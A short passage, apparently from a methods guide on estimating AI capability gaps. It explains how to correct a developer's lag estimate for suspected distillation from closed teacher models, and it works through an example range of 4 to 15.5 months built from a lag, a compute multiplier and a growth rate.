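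An analyst correcting a gap estimate should report the developer's exposure to closed models' outputs separately from the assumed effect of that exposure. The analyst should name the suspected teacher models and state whether the evidence is an admission, a document or an allegation, and whether the teachers were released early enough to have been used. If the correction uses a compute multiplier, the analyst should also state which tests and model sizes it came from and what growth rate converts it into months.

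The final range should combine these uncertainties. For Epoch's period from January to May 2026, an analyst might take a measured lag of four to six months, a multiplier of 1 to 3, and growth in effective computation of 4 to 30 times a year. The no-teacher lag would then be between 4 and 15.5 months. The lower end combines the shortest measured lag with no saving from distillation, and the upper end combines the longest measured lag, the largest saving and the slowest growth. The analyst should state that these limits are assumptions rather than a 90% interval.

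Reporting how much each input contributes to the range would show what to measure next. In this example, the rule for calling two models level accounts for only two months of the range. Raising the multiplier from 1 to 3 adds 3.9 months at the fastest growth rate and 9.5 months at the slowest, so better evidence about the multiplier and the growth rate would narrow the range far more than more precise benchmark scores would.
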